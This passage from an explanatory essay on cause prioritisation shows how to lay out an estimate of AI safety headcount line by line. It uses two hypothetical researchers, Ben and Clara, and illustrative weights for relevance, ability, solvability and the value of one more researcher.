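80,000 Hours' scores sometimes imply that one problem is 10,000 times as pressing as another. The organization doesn't believe the differences are really that large, partly because a very high score may just reflect a mistake, as Clara's first figure did.

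### How to report the estimate

Someone who reads only the final number can't tell which of these choices produced it. The report should therefore start with the nominal total and put each discount on its own line, with a reason. Ben might do it as follows, with illustrative weights.

| Line | Ben's entry | Reason or source |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and date | Extinction risk from AI, September 2025 | Decides who is in scope |
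| Nominal total | 1,109 full-time equivalents | McAleese's count |
| People missed | +555 (0 to +1,109) | Past revisions were mostly upward |
| Relevance of empirical staff | −182 | Weight of 0.8 (0.6–1); some work only makes products more reliable |
| Relevance of non-technical staff | −551 | Weight of 0.25 (0.1–0.5); one centre's estimate |
| Work judged useless | −18 | Theory; Ben doesn't expect it to produce usable methods in time |
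| Ability | −548 | Weight of 0.4 (0.25–0.7); Norwegian publication records |
| Effective effort | 365 (103–1,190) | The range combines all the extremes |
| Reference unit | One year of full-time, fully relevant empirical research | By an average member of the most productive fifth |
| Solvability | 6.7% for a doubling | 1,664 useful people of average ability would solve 10% |
| Value of one more person | 7.3 in a million | Average ability, on fully relevant empirical work |
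| The same for an average newcomer | 4.0 in a million | Average member of the whole field |
| Harm, not subtracted | 3 days to 8 weeks of lost time | Estimates by Christiano and his critic for RLHF |

The ability discount comes last so that every line above it is a number of people, which others can check against a list. After the discount, the total is in units of Ben's reference researcher, so nobody can check the figure of 365 by counting people on staff pages.

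Separate lines let readers replace the weights they disagree with. A reader who values theory can put back the 18 theorists, which raises Ben's effective effort by only 7. A reader who thinks all the non-technical staff are fully relevant can put back 551 people, which raises it by 220. The argument about governance therefore matters about 30 times as much to Ben's total as the one about theory, although theory may provoke more debate.

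Harm has its own line so that it doesn't distort the headcount. If Ben works on empirical safety himself, he should add a line for that too.

### "Only a handful of people work on the real problem"

People who think most AI safety research is misdirected often make a claim like this. It combines a definition, several discounts and a count, but states only the result. Here is what Clara would have to add, again with illustrative weights:

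| Line | In the claim | Clara's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | "The real problem" | Keeping superintelligent AI from causing extinction |
| Nominal total | Missing | 1,109 |
| People missed | Missing | +555 (0 to +1,109) |
| Relevance | Missing | −733 |
| Work judged useless | Missing | −913, because she doesn't expect lessons from current models to carry over |
| People left | "A handful" | 18 (12–73) |
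| Ability and reference unit | Missing | 7.2, in researchers from the top fifth |
| Solvability | Missing | 1.5% for a doubling |
| Value of one more person | Missing | 85 in a million for a theorist, 0.9 for an average newcomer |
| Harm | Missing | 3 days to 8 weeks of lost time |

The largest missing discount is for the 913 people whose work Clara judges useless. Clara means that over a thousand people have joined the field and she doubts that more than a few of them are helping, but someone who hears "only a handful" may think that few have joined. Recruiting more people would help with a shortage of staff, but Clara objects to what the staff work on.

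Even on Clara's definition, "a handful" is probably too low for theory as a whole. Her range runs from McAleese's count of 12 to the sum of Arb Research's highest figures. If there are 73 theorists, she would value the next one at about 30 in a million instead of 85.

The claim can be true of a single agenda. Arb Research estimates that three people work on the learning-theoretic agenda, the research programme that includes infra-Bayesianism. But it also gives a range of 1–10 people for at least ten other agendas, including tests of whether models can hide secret messages in their output, which is empirical work that Clara would discount. Researchers on any of these agendas could say that only a handful of people work on what they consider the real problem. Choosing between the agendas therefore has to depend on the reasons for discounting everyone else's work, not on the small number.

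Clara could state her claim in a few sentences that others could check: "About 1,660 people work on AI safety, and roughly 18 of them (12 to 73) do foundational theory. I give the others no weight because I don't think experiments on current models will tell us how to control superintelligence. If I'm right, and if 1,664 theorists would solve a tenth of the problem, one more theorist would lower the risk of extinction by about 85 in a million." Ben could then accept the count, reject the second sentence and ask Clara how she arrived at a tenth.
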